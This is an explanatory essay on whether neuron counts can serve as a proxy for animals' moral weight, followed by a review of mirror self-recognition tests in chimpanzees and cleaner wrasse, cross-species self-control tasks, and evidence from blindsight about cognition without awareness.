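Governments often estimate how much a policy will affect people's well-being, but they almost never do so for animals. In *Quantifying Animal Well-Being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons*, Budolfson and Spears attribute this partly to prejudice and partly to the lack of a good way to put human and animal well-being on one scale. In *Public Policy, Consequentialism, the Environment, and Nonhuman Animals* (2020), they suggested that neuron counts might serve as a proxy for how much well-being a member of each species can have, much as economists estimate how well off people are from their spending, which is a crude measure but is available and roughly right.

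William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism (a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources), similarly suggested in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that because pain comes from the activity of neurons, it should not matter more if those neurons are in four hundred chickens than in one human. Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* (2022) reports that in his totals, humans outweighed all farmed animals by 30 to 1, and wild fish outweighed humans by 17 to 1.

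Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, used neuron counts to compare diets. About 42 chickens provide as many calories as a third of a cow, so someone who eats beef instead of chicken kills far fewer animals. But a cow might matter more than a chicken. He estimated that cows have six times as many neurons in the cortex as chickens, noted that most people value cows about ten times as highly, and rounded up to twenty. Even at that rate, a third of a cow is equivalent to about six chickens, far fewer than 42.

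None of these writers equates an animal's moral weight (how much its welfare counts in a comparison between species) with its number of neurons. MacAskill called the method a very rough heuristic. In *Vertebrate neuron counts*, a background paper for MacAskill's book, Fabiano (2023) calls the count a plausible proxy, "albeit an imperfect one". He accepts that behaviour and neuroscience would often give a better answer for a particular pair of species, but he counted neurons because nobody could do that analysis for every vertebrate.

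### Ten people or 5,000 chickens

The fullest examination of the idea is a 2022 report for the research group Rethink Priorities. In it, Adam Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, shows how the multiplier would work. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so a human has about 390 times as many. One unit of chicken welfare therefore counts as 1/390, or 0.002564, of a unit of human welfare. Now suppose that one policy would raise the welfare of ten people from six to eight on a ten-point scale, and another would do the same for 5,000 chickens:

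- people: 10 × 2 = 20 units
- chickens: 5,000 × 2 × 0.002564 = 25.6 units

Shriver gives the chickens' total as 12.82 and concludes that the people should come first, but he left out the two-point gain when he multiplied. Correcting the error puts the chickens first. The break-even point is about 3,900 chickens. With 3,000, their total would be 15.4 units and the people would come first.

The example also assumes that moral weight rises in direct proportion to neuron count, which the proposal doesn't require. *On Moral Scaling Laws* describes how it could rise faster or more slowly, depending on how much each interaction between parts of a brain contributes. The choice of formula can matter more than the counts. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2015) compared several formulas, using 100,000 neurons for a typical insect and about 200 million for a chicken. With these figures, one chicken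 counts as much as 2,000 insects if weight is directly proportional to neuron count, but only about 45 if weight rises with the square root of the count.

### A survey of intuitions

Alexander tested whether neuron counts match people's intuitions about moral value by asking his Tumblr followers how many of each animal would equal one adult human. Fifty people answered. Slate Star Codex's *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* (2019) reported a close fit. For example, a human has 53 times as many cortical neurons as a cow, and the median answer for cows was 50. The encephalization quotient fit much worse, since it would make a human worth only 15 cows.

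A reader who goes by Tibbar then put the question to 263 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and got far lower numbers. Alexander withdrew part of his claim in *Partial Retraction Of Post On Animal Value And Neural Number*. To explain the difference, David Moss and Willem Sleegers of Rethink Priorities ran a larger survey on the same website, with better pay and 526 responses. Many of their respondents said that no number of some animals could equal a human, and the result depended on how the researchers treated these answers.

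| Animal | Cortical neurons in one human, as a multiple of the animal's | Alexander's median (50 people) | Tibbar's median (263) | Rethink Priorities' median, refusals counted as very high numbers (526) | Rethink Priorities' median, refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 2.6 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Elephant | 2.9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pig | 38 | 35 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Cow | 53 | 50 | 3 | 50 | 6 |
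| Chicken | 320 | 500 | 25 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Lobster | 160,000 | 4,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 75 |

The results were close to Alexander's when the refusals were counted and close to Tibbar's when they were dropped. Alexander had told people to leave a question blank or enter 99999 if they thought an animal had no comparable value. Slate Star Codex's *Update To Partial Retraction Of Animal Value And Neuron Number* explains that Tibbar's survey lacked this instruction because the link to the original form was broken.

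The medians also don't show how much people disagree. Depending on the species, between 14% and 33% of Rethink Priorities' respondents valued one animal as highly as one human, while 18% to 32% said that no number of animals would be enough. For cows, hardly anyone gave an answer near the median of 50. The 30th percentile was 4 and the 70th was a million.

Median values correlated strongly with neuron counts in all three surveys, even though the values differed by a factor of ten or more. The correlation remained just as strong when Moss and Sleegers replaced the medians with a plain ranking from one to six. The surveys therefore show that people ranked the six animals roughly in order of neuron count, but they give little support to any particular ratio. The lobster's ratio has a further problem because lobsters have no cortex, so Alexander's figure of 100,000 cortical neurons must come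 from their whole nervous system.

A better match with intuition would still be weak support, because the intuitions may be wrong. Shriver points out that people also find chimpanzees cuter than pigs, pigs cuter than chickens and chickens cuter than shrimp, but that doesn't show that cuteness measures moral weight. Defenders of neuron counts need a reason to think that extra neurons make an animal's welfare matter more. Shriver found so few explicit arguments for this that he had to construct several himself.

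### Intelligence as the link

The best-researched argument is that animals with more neurons are more intelligent, and that more intelligent animals have greater moral weight. The dispute over *Tyrannosaurus* showed that the first claim is unreliable for comparisons between distantly related groups. In a later comment, Shriver adds that researchers who compare general intelligence across species have reached no consensus that neuron counts track it.

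He also rejects the second step. An animal could become better at solving problems without feeling anything more intensely, and the reverse also seems possible. Few people think that intelligence determines how much a person's pain matters. As the philosopher Peter Singer has argued, most of us would not dismiss the pain of a child, or of an adult with a cognitive impairment, because they scored low on an intelligence test.

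Intelligence might even reduce suffering. Rethink Priorities' summary of the report gives the example of a person in severe pain, who can find some relief in the thought that it will soon be over. A less sophisticated animal may have no such comfort. Shriver also considers a more complicated relationship, in which animals with very few neurons can't suffer and extra neurons increase suffering only over some middle range. No evidence establishes how suffering changes with neuron count, so a multiplier that rises steadily from beetles to humans is a guess.

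These replies assume that only good and bad feelings give an animal moral weight, which some philosophers dispute. Fabiano notes that cognitive capacity is perhaps the most frequently cited basis for moral status. Someone who bases moral status on cognitive capacity can value a human above a chicken without claiming that the human's pain is any worse. Their only objection to neuron counts would be that they measure cognitive capacity badly. But most decisions about cages and slaughter methods depend on what the animals feel, so the argument from intelligence is weak there.

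### Does each neuron add something?

A more direct argument is that neurons themselves contribute value. According to panpsychism, consciousness is present throughout nature, so even a single neuron might have a little of it. Few people accept this, but someone who gave it a one-in-ten chance might think large brains deserve some extra weight.

Shriver replies that a neuron on its own is neither a pain neuron nor a pleasure neuron. It receives signals, and when they reach a threshold it fires and passes a signal on. A neuron that carries injury signals in a circuit that produces pain would do exactly the same thing in a circuit that produces pleasure, or in one that produces no feeling, good or bad. Adding a neuron therefore gives no reason to expect more suffering rather than more pleasure or neither. The same is true of any group of neurons that could work equally well in all three kinds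 of circuit.

This leaves open the possibility that each neuron adds to the strength of whatever the brain as a whole feels. Shriver argues against that idea with a thought experiment. He takes a network of eight neurons that turns certain inputs into a certain output, and replaces one of its direct connections with a chain of five extra neurons. Each neuron in the chain always makes the next one fire, so the network still gives the same output for every input. If every neuron added to the capacity for feeling, going from eight neurons to thirteen would give the network 62.5% more moral weight, and no observation of what it does could reveal the difference. Shriver finds this implausible.

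Defenders of neuron counts can fairly reply that a proxy only has to work for real brains, not imaginary networks, and that real brains contain few useless relays. Evolution tends to eliminate them, and a developing brain prunes connections and cells it doesn't need. Defenders can therefore say that extra neurons in a real animal nearly always do some work, but that work need not have anything to do with feeling. A male elephant seal needs a larger brain than a female to move his heavier body, but few people would give him more moral weight for that reason.

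Shriver's more general objection is based on how neurons combine their signals. One neuron's signal may make the next neuron fire, another's may raise the chance of firing by only 10%, and a third's may lower it. A pain response can depend on many neurons firing, on a few firing rapidly, or on activity in some regions and inactivity in another. Any response also has a maximum, beyond which more firing has no effect. Evolution favours animals that respond appropriately to injury, which gives no reason to expect pain to keep increasing with the number of neurons involved.

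### Share of the brain, and share of the mind

The essayist Brian Tomasik has suggested that the proportion of active neurons may matter more than the number. In *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?*, on his site Reducing Suffering, he compares a person stubbing a toe with a fruit fly dying of an electric shock. The stubbed toe may well activate more neurons, since a person has hundreds of thousands of times as many as a fly. Yet the person barely minds, while the shock may be the most overwhelming event possible for the fly. On this view, an animal with a tiny brain could suffer as badly as one with a large brain, or worse.

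Proportions have a version of the relay problem, as Shriver notes. If an animal gained thousands of new neurons for colour vision and its pain circuits stayed the same, the share of its brain that is active during pain would fall, but it is hard to see why its pain would lessen too.

Tomasik is undecided, and his essay gives arguments on both sides. In favour of giving larger brains more weight, he cites Robert Wiblin, who imagines a mouse and a "Mouse+", which has the mouse's whole brain plus a lot of extra machinery. Mouse+ can do everything the mouse can and more, so perhaps it should count for at least slightly more. In favour of counting individuals equally, Tomasik imagines that a scientist moves half of someone's brain into a second body, and both halves recover enough to live as separate people. Most of us would feel more concern for the two people than for the original one, although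 the number of neurons hasn't changed. MacAskill's reasoning about the four hundred chickens implies that dividing the brain should make no difference.

### What human brains show

Humans can rate their own pain, so they offer the best test of whether more neurons go with stronger feelings. Some studies of brain volume seem to show that they do. In one that Shriver cites, healthy volunteers underwent 20 minutes of painful stimulation a day for eight days, and their grey matter increased in several regions. In another, people who were more sensitive to heat and cold had a thicker cortex in an area that processes touch. But research on chronic pain mostly finds the reverse, a loss of volume in regions associated with pain, such as the thinner cortex of people with irritable bowel syndrome. Volume is also an uncertain guide to the number of neurons, so even a consistent pattern would support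 the link only indirectly.

Scans of brain activity give similar evidence. Within one person, several regions usually become more active as pain gets worse. Comparing people is harder, because two patients who both rate their pain eight out of ten can show quite different activity. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues used machine learning to find a pattern of brain activity that identified, with over 90% accuracy, whether someone was in acute physical pain. Activity rose in some places and fell in others, and a simple count of active neurons would have missed the decreases. Researchers have since looked hard for a general brain signature of pain. According to Shriver, none of the leading researchers has proposed that the number of active neurons measures how much pain a person feels.

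This evidence is limited because neuron number varies far less among people than between a human and a chicken. An effect too small to see within one species might be large across a 390-fold gap. The studies show that neuroscience doesn't support the multiplier, but they don't show that the multiplier is wrong.

The cerebellum is a more serious problem, since people born without one are still conscious. No one believes that these people have only about a fifth of the moral weight of anyone else. But they have 69 billion fewer neurons, so if the raw count determined moral weight, they would have that weight, and each would count as 77 chickens instead of 390.

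Defenders can avoid the problem by counting only the neurons in the cortex, as Alexander did. This also cuts an elephant's weight from three times a human's to about a third. But this choice assumes that feelings arise in the cortex, and some theories place them in the midbrain. The count therefore depends on a disputed theory and is not as objective as it seems. Counting neurons in the right region would still not be enough, because many experiences are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and the neurons that produce them may contribute nothing to welfare.

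### Richer experience

Extra neurons seem more likely to make experience richer than to make pain stronger. A brain that represents more points on the skin, or more shades of colour, plausibly has a more detailed experience. On this view, the neurons that a large animal needs for its large body would count in its favour, though they are the basis of a standard objection to using neuron counts. *Experience size* develops a related idea. It treats everything a subject feels at one moment, such as a field of vision, pressures on the body and an inner monologue, as a bundle, and considers whether one subject's bundle can be bigger than another's.

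But an experience can be more detailed without being more valuable. Shriver imagines two people who enjoy some blueberries equally, though one can detect many more subtleties of taste and texture. If only the enjoyment matters, their experiences are equally valuable.

Detail in the enjoyment itself could matter. In 2020, Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton introduced the term "evaluative richness" for how finely an animal's good and bad feelings vary. It has two parts: how many things the animal can take into account at once when forming an overall feeling, and how small a difference between them it can register. An animal with high evaluative richness might weigh hunger, cold, a sore foot and a nearby rival together, and feel slightly different when any of them changes.

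The philosopher Henry Shevlin proposes two accounts of how this could affect the range of an animal's feelings. Suppose a simple animal has five levels of feeling, from −2 to +2, and a more complex animal has 21. On the compression account, the new levels fit between the old ones, so the complex animal's feelings still run from −2 to +2, but in steps of 0.2 instead of 1. On the expansion account, the steps stay the same size and the new levels extend the scale, so the complex animal's feelings run from −10 to +10 and it has a greater capacity to suffer than the simple animal.

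Shriver sees no particular reason to prefer expansion. The question would be hard to settle with behavioural experiments, because they can show how many differences an animal distinguishes without showing how far apart the extremes feel. Still, this is the most promising argument for the proxy, since it at least describes how additional neurons could increase suffering. But the relevant neurons would be those involved in evaluation, and a whole-brain count includes all the others.

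### Minimum capacities

Pain must require some minimum number of neurons. Shriver suggests that an animal would need at least a representation of its body, a way of registering how bad an injury is, and a connection to behaviour. More neurons can support more of these abilities, so an animal's neuron count might indicate how many important thresholds it has crossed.

Bees show why it is risky to infer abilities from neuron counts. With fewer than a million neurons, they can recognise by sight an object they have only felt, adapt flexibly to new tasks and apparently play. Researchers once thought that such abilities required large brains. If a particular ability matters, it is better to test for it than to guess from the number of neurons. Philosophers and scientists have proposed many candidates for abilities that matter, including trace conditioning and reversal learning, in which an animal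 has to learn that the reward has switched from one choice to the other.

Most species have never been tested. For these, the neuron count might still be useful as an initial guess, to be replaced as soon as someone runs the experiments.

### Many minds in one brain

Another argument supports a similar multiplier without assuming that a human feels more pain than a chicken. Parts of a brain might themselves be conscious, with feelings that the whole person or animal never notices. If the number of such parts rises with the number of neurons, a human brain could contain about 400 times as much pain as a chicken's, even when the two seem to suffer equally.

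Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, set out two premises: that some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated alone, and that such parts remain conscious inside a larger conscious system. They support the second premise with a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1978. In it, the people of China, linked by radio, each perform a simple task so that together they reproduce the workings of one human mind for an hour. Block thought it absurd that the whole would be conscious, and used the case to argue against functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. But some philosophers accept that the whole would be conscious. If they are right, a conscious whole can have conscious parts, because the people in it remain conscious.

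The argument can matter even to someone who doubts it. Suppose a person gives each premise a 20% chance, and so a 4% chance to both being true. If both are true, a human brain contains 400 conscious subjects for every one in a chicken's. Otherwise, each brain contains one. The expected number in the human is 0.04 × 400 + 0.96 × 1, or about 17, so one human counts as much as 17 chickens. If the conscious parts could be as small as 10,000 neurons, both brains would contain many of them, and the ratio of expected numbers would rise back to about 390.

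Fischer and colleagues nonetheless advise against acting on the idea, and consider the premises very unlikely. Most scientific theories of consciousness identify brain activity that accompanies people's reports of experience. It does not follow that the same activity would be conscious in a fragment of brain that cannot report anything. Functionalism doesn't support the idea either, because it requires the right organisation and not just enough neurons. A piece of human brain with as many neurons as a fruit fly's brain evolved to do one small part of what keeps a human alive, so there is no reason to expect it to work like a brain that evolved to keep a whole fly alive.

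Someone who takes the hypothesis seriously might also have to put insects ahead of people, a conclusion its supporters don't want. If consciousness requires so little that fragments of a human brain can have it, ants and mites are more likely to be conscious too, and about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any moment.

The two halves of the cerebrum, which the philosopher Luke Roelofs points to, are the strongest case for conscious parts. People who have lost one half can still say they are conscious. But what remains includes the midbrain, which both halves normally share, so a whole brain may not contain two complete candidates for consciousness. Roelofs adds that if conscious parts can overlap, there may be no definite number of them. A chicken's brain also has two halves, so this case would not favour humans anyway.

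### The case for counting anyway

Despite these weaknesses, Shriver accepts that neuron counts would improve on current practice in economics, which usually gives animals no weight. If a pig has some welfare, a weight that is too low is closer to the truth than zero. But the same argument supports any other method that gives animals some weight, including treating equal suffering as equally important in every species. Some people hold that view, and Shriver thinks any weighting should allow for the possibility that they are right.

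Anyone can also check a neuron count, which matters when a decision affects millions of animals of several species. But the data have gaps. Fabiano found no count for cattle and substituted the greater kudu, an African antelope. For farmed fish, which weigh 67.5 g on average by one estimate, he used a knifefish of about 10 g. For wild fish, he used the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, and assumed that half its brain cells are neurons. He estimates that wild fish have 91% of all the neurons in living vertebrates, so an error in the wrasse figure could change the worldwide total more than errors in the figures for all farmed animals combined.

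Better laboratory work could fix those gaps, but it would not remove Shriver's main objection to the claim of measurability. The quantity that plausibly matters is the rate at which the relevant parts of the brain process information. That rate depends on connections, distances, firing rates and energy supply as well as the number of neurons, and no one can measure all of these for a whole brain. Neuron counts are easy to measure because they leave out most of these factors.

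Some people in the effective altruism movement still prefer neuron counts to scores based on lists of traits. They regard behaviour as weak evidence unless we also know what is happening inside the brain, since video game characters display many of the listed behaviours without feeling anything. They also find the assumptions behind a neuron count easier to see than those behind a complicated scoring system. Their objection to relying on behaviour alone is a good one, but it is a reason to study how an animal's brain works, and a neuron count gives almost no information about that.

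The choice of multiplier may not change some practical decisions. Fischer and colleagues cite estimates, which they did not check, that campaigns to persuade companies to improve chickens' lives do at least 5,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities, if a chicken's welfare counts as much as a human's. Weighting chickens by neuron count divides that figure by 390, which still leaves the campaigns doing about 13 times as much good per dollar, so a donor who accepts the estimates could use this weighting and still choose the campaigns.

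Shriver recommends using neuron counts as one input among several, alongside evidence of particular abilities. This would limit the damage from a misleading count, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each input. If neuron counts received most of the weight, the combined score would have the same faults as the count alone.

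## The mirror test, the self-control test and a small fish

Testing an animal's abilities directly avoids having to guess them from its brain. The best-known test of this kind uses a mirror. The American psychologist Gordon Gallup (1970), in *Chimpanzees*, used it to find out whether apes recognise themselves:

1. He gave four chimpanzees, each housed alone, a mirror for ten days. At first they threatened their reflections as if facing strangers. After a few days they were using the mirror to pick food from their teeth and look at parts of their bodies they had never seen.
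2. He anaesthetised each animal and painted odourless red dye on one eyebrow and the opposite ear, where it couldn't see the marks directly.
3. When they had woken, he counted how often they touched the marks without a mirror.
4. He brought the mirror back and counted again.

All four chimpanzees touched the marks when the mirror was present, and one then sniffed its fingers. Two marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror ignored their marks for half an hour, and several species of macaque failed even after long exposure. Gallup concluded that chimpanzees are self-aware, meaning they can become the object of their own attention. He later argued that an animal with this ability can also think about its past and future and about what others know. According to Distillations' *Extended Family* (2026), a history of the test, he considered monkeys mindless.

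Most species fail the mirror test, including gibbons, monkeys, dogs, cats, pigs and pandas. About 65% of human infants pass by 18 months. Researchers have reported passes in dolphins, elephants and magpies, but in Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?*, Gallup said the evidence was compelling only for chimpanzees, orangutans and humans. Dolphins can't touch a mark on their heads, so observers have to judge from how the animals twist in front of the mirror. An elephant called Happy touched a white cross on her temple with her trunk, but ignored it two months later. Elephants cover themselves in mud, so she may not have cared about the mark.

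A pass can be as ambiguous as a failure. In 1981 the behaviourist B. F. Skinner and his colleagues rewarded pigeons for using a mirror to find spots on the walls of their box. The pigeons then pecked at spots on their own chests that they could see only in the mirror. Gallup replied that giving someone the answers to an IQ test does not discredit the test, and he insisted that only untrained responses count.

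### A fish scrapes its throat

The cleaner wrasse is a finger-length reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. The biologist Masanori Kohda chose it after another species he had tested paid little attention to its mark. He reasoned that a wrasse would care about a spot that looked like a parasite.

Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, gave ten wild-caught wrasse a mirror. Seven attacked their reflections. The attacks stopped within a week, and meanwhile the fish began behaving oddly in front of the mirror, such as by swimming upside down, which they never did when facing another wrasse through glass. The team then injected a brown dot, 1 mm by 2 mm, under the skin of eight fish. Only the four with a dot on the throat provided usable evidence, because wrasse often scrape their heads and sides anyway. Three of these four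 scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank, a total of 37 times. None did so with a transparent dot, or with a brown dot while the mirror was covered.

Kohda's team argued that if scraping counts as a pass in dolphins, it should count in fish. They did not conclude that the fish were self-aware, and argued that the easiest way to accept this result is to stop treating a pass as proof of self-awareness.

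Gallup disputed that the wrasse had passed the test. He pointed out that they have an "evolutionary, hardwired preoccupation" with parasite-like spots. He suggested to National Geographic that a fish might scrape its throat to alert the "other" fish in the mirror to a parasite. In 2020 he and James Anderson added that scraping could be contagious, like yawning. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019), the primatologist Frans de Waal worried that the fish could feel the injected dot. Rhesus macaques fail the normal test, but some that had been surgically fitted with head implants used a mirror to groom around them. Feeling something while also seeing it may help an animal connect the reflection with its own body, even if neither is enough alone.

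### Testing the objections

*Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments designed to address these criticisms.

| Possible explanation | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The first result was a fluke | New team members tested 14 new fish | All 14 scraped their throats, but only with the mirror |
| The fish feel the dot | Six fish had the dot about 3 mm deep instead of less than 1 mm | They scraped about equally often with and without the mirror |
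| Seeing a marked fish triggers scraping | Six marked fish that had already passed saw a marked neighbour through glass | None scraped in two hours |
| Any visible mark triggers scraping | Six fish had green, blue and brown dots in turn | All scraped the brown dot, and none scraped the others |
| The fish had only learned to ignore a rival in one place | The team moved the mirror for six fish | None attacked the reflection |
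| Seeing a mark triggers scraping even in fish new to mirrors | Nine marked fish saw a mirror for the first time | Five scraped within two hours, though less often than experienced fish |

The test with a marked neighbour is the best answer to both Gallup and de Waal. Each fish had a dot that it might have felt and could see a similar dot on another wrasse, yet it didn't scrape. The deep injections are less conclusive. They show how fish react to strong irritation, but faint irritation might still contribute when a fish also sees the dot in a mirror.

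Including the four fish from 2019, 17 of 18 wrasse had now passed, compared with about 40% of 97 chimpanzees, half of six orangutans and 30% of 15 gorillas. This doesn't mean that wrasse are more self-aware than chimpanzees, because whether an animal passes depends partly on whether it cares about the mark. If the team had used only green dots, all six fish that saw them would have failed. A failure is therefore weak evidence that an animal can't recognise itself.

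### Photographs and first encounters

A fish could also pass by noticing that the reflection moves when it does, without knowing its own appearance. Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, tested this with photographs, which don't move. Ten wrasse that had never seen a mirror attacked photographs of themselves about as often as photographs of strangers. After all ten had passed the mark test, they attacked photographs of strangers about 20 times in five minutes and photographs of themselves only 1.4 times. They attacked pictures of their own face on a stranger's body 2.1 times, and pictures of a stranger's face on their own body 19 times.

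The fish might still have mistaken their own face for a harmless acquaintance's. The team therefore showed each of eight other fish a photograph of itself with a brown dot on the throat. Six scraped their own throats, and none did so when shown a familiar fish with a dot or themselves without one. This is hard to explain if they took the fish in the photograph for an acquaintance. But one fish made 14 of the 22 scrapes, and three others scraped only once each, so the result needs repeating with more fish.

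*Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* (Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment, in which wrasse saw photographs of strangers 10% larger or smaller than themselves. Fish without mirror experience threatened both. Eight fish that had passed the mark test threatened the larger stranger less, and on seeing its photograph they often swam back to the mirror, as if to check their own size. Kobayashi's team concluded that wrasse have private self-awareness, meaning awareness of their own mental states. The psychologist Alain Morin has argued that the photograph experiments show at most "one single, tiny, aspect" of it. Morin's reading seems closer to the evidence, because an animal can remember its size or its face without reflecting on its thoughts.

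In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror. Six scraped their throats within two hours of the mirror appearing, the quickest after about half an hour. Sogawa's team argued that nothing could learn to be self-aware so fast, so the fish must have been self-aware already, and that self-awareness probably goes back at least 450 million years to the early bony fishes.

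In 2022 the same laboratory had found nearly the same thing in five of nine fish, and had expected sceptics to cite it as evidence against self-recognition. Gallup had reasoned that an animal new to mirrors should fail because it hasn't yet worked out whose reflection it is seeing. A quick pass could mean that the fish has a sense of itself or that it scrapes for some simpler reason, and speed alone doesn't show which. The order of events gives some support to a sense of self, since the fish scraped only after they had stopped attacking the reflection and had spent time moving and watching it. All these wrasse experiments come from Kohda's laboratory in Osaka, and Gallup and Anderson had asked for replication, ideally elsewhere.

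### Self-recognition in degrees

De Waal thought both sides were wrong to ask simply whether an animal has a self-concept. Every animal needs some sense of itself. A monkey, for example, has to judge whether a branch will bear its weight and whether it could win a fight. Reactions to mirrors also vary among species that fail the mark test. A robin may attack its reflection in a window repeatedly, while a dog soon loses interest. Capuchin monkeys fail the test, but females made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflection as with an unfamiliar monkey, so they evidently don't take it for a stranger. De Waal compared self-awareness to an onion that grows layer by layer, and placed the wrasse of the 2019 study with monkeys, below apes.

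His proposal fits the variety of results better than a division between apes and all other animals. But it still ranks species by how they deal with mirrors, which suits animals that rely on sight. Dogs spend longer sniffing their own urine when someone has altered its smell, and a dog might recognise itself by smell while ignoring its reflection.

Even a perfect test of self-recognition would not be a test of sentience, because an animal can feel a burn on its face without having any concept of that face. The wrasse experiments are a reason to take fish minds more seriously, but they don't show whether a wrasse feels pain when it scrapes its throat on gravel.

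### Reaching around a cylinder

Researchers who want to compare many species usually prefer tasks that are easier to score. Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave two tests of self-control to 567 animals from 36 species, including sparrows, gerbils, dogs, monkeys and apes.

In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the open end. The experimenter then swaps the tube for a transparent one, and the animal has to resist reaching straight for the visible food and bumping into the wall. In the A-not-B container task, the animal finds food under the same container several times. The experimenter then moves the food to another container while the animal watches, and the animal has to search the new container instead of the old one.

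Great apes did best. Absolute brain size predicted a species' score better than brain size relative to body size. One proposed reason is that a larger brain has to reorganise into more specialised parts as its neurons move further apart. Among primates, species with more varied diets also tended to score higher, but group size did not predict scores.

But the sample included few birds. Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) gave the cylinder task to ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows, and could not distinguish their performance from that of great apes. The ravens made no mistakes, though a chimpanzee's brain weighs more than 20 times as much as a raven's. Herculano-Houzel has argued that neuron counts explain the scores better than brain size, since crows have so many neurons packed into their forebrains. The task is a poor way to decide between these explanations, because a species that gets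 every trial right might also have passed a much harder test.

The brain measure that best predicts performance also depends on the task. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* (Bryer, Koopman and colleagues, 2022) pooled 49 studies in which birds and mammals of 33 species had to choose the larger of two quantities. The density of neurons in the cortex, or its counterpart in birds, was among the strongest predictors of how fine a difference a species could detect. Other researchers have linked tool use and innovation to relative brain size. Someone who prefers a particular measure can therefore usually find a test that supports it.

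### Hands, eyes and experience

Scores on both self-control tasks depend on more than self-control. In the container task, the animal has to follow a human hand as it moves the food, which primates are used to doing and birds are not. Sarah Jelbert and colleagues (2016) trained some New Caledonian crows to track food that a person moved, and gave others unrelated training that involved holding back a response. The crows trained to track food were more likely to pass the container task afterwards. Their earlier failures were therefore probably due more to difficulty following hands than to poor self-control.

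The cylinder task requires an animal to understand that a transparent object can be solid. Jayden van Horik and colleagues (2018) found that pheasants did better on it after experience with other transparent barriers. Birds that were more persistent in a separate task also made more mistakes, so the cylinder task can make a persistent bird look impulsive. Incentives also affect performance. Bryer's team cites experiments in which honeybees distinguished four items from eight 54% of the time when researchers only rewarded correct choices, and 64% when they also punished wrong ones.

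Combining many tasks into a battery should make the result depend less on any one of them, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the tasks share. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave a battery of physical and social problems to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on physical problems, such as tracking a hidden reward, but the children did about twice as well on social ones, such as following a pointing finger. David Leavens and colleagues (2019) objected that comparisons of this kind confuse species with upbringing. The children had grown up among people who point, and a member of their own species tested them, while the apes were often tested through cage mesh. Simone Pika and colleagues (2020) adapted the battery for eight hand-raised ravens, which at four months old scored about as well as adult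 great apes.

### Is there one intelligence to measure?

Ranking species by cleverness makes sense only if cleverness is roughly a single trait, and there is some evidence that it is. Simon Reader and colleagues (2011) counted published reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and difficult foraging in 62 primate species, and found that species with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many reports of the others.

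Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, argue that it is a mistake to control for animals' eyes, hands and wings in order to measure pure thinking, as researchers usually do. They doubt that there is any pure thinking to isolate. In primates, areas that process vision extend throughout the cortex, including regions involved in memory and number, and no clear boundary separates seeing from thinking.

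Human babies also take the A-not-B test. A baby who fails can pass if someone attaches weights to its arms partway through, or stands it up instead of sitting it down. These changes shouldn't matter if the test measured only whether the baby has a stable idea of a hidden object. Thumbs seem to matter too. In a study of three monkey species, whether a conjuring trick fooled the animals depended on how well they could oppose their thumbs, as the conjuror does.

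Barton and Barrett conclude that intelligence is an abstraction modelled on humans. They observe that people call crows feathered apes but never call apes wingless crows. Other biologists, including Zegni Triki and colleagues, still think general cognition can be separated from sensing and moving, and Reader's correlations are easier to explain if these biologists are right. But those correlations are among primates, which have similar bodies, so they give little reason to expect that the intelligence of a chicken, an octopus and a bee can be measured on one scale.

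### Clever without feeling, feeling without cleverness

A high score on even a fair intelligence test would be weak evidence of sentience if brains can do demanding work without experience, and human brains apparently can. In the 1970s Lawrence Weiskrantz studied a man who had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation and reported seeing nothing in at least half of his left visual field. When Weiskrantz asked him to guess, he could point to lights there and tell an X from an O far more accurately than chance would predict. Weiskrantz called this blindsight. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described another patient, blind after two strokes, who walked down a cluttered corridor without hitting anything and didn't know he had avoided obstacles.

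People with normal sight also process things they don't consciously see. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (1998) asked volunteers to judge whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Just before each number, they briefly flashed another between strings of random letters, so that the volunteers couldn't see it. The volunteers answered faster when both numbers were on the same side of five. Simon van Gaal and colleagues (2010) hid a signal to withhold a response. The unseen signal slowed people's responses and activated frontal brain areas involved in stopping an action. Some of the brain processes involved in self-control can therefore begin without awareness of the signal that triggers them.

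The philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that blindsight is really faint conscious vision that cautious patients decline to report. Blindsight patients also rarely use what they can't see until someone tells them to guess. The effects of hidden numbers and signals are small and brief, and nobody has shown that a person can get through a whole battery of tests unconsciously. So these findings don't show that an animal could be clever without feeling anything, but they do show that researchers have to find out which abilities require awareness, since they can't tell from how difficult a task is.

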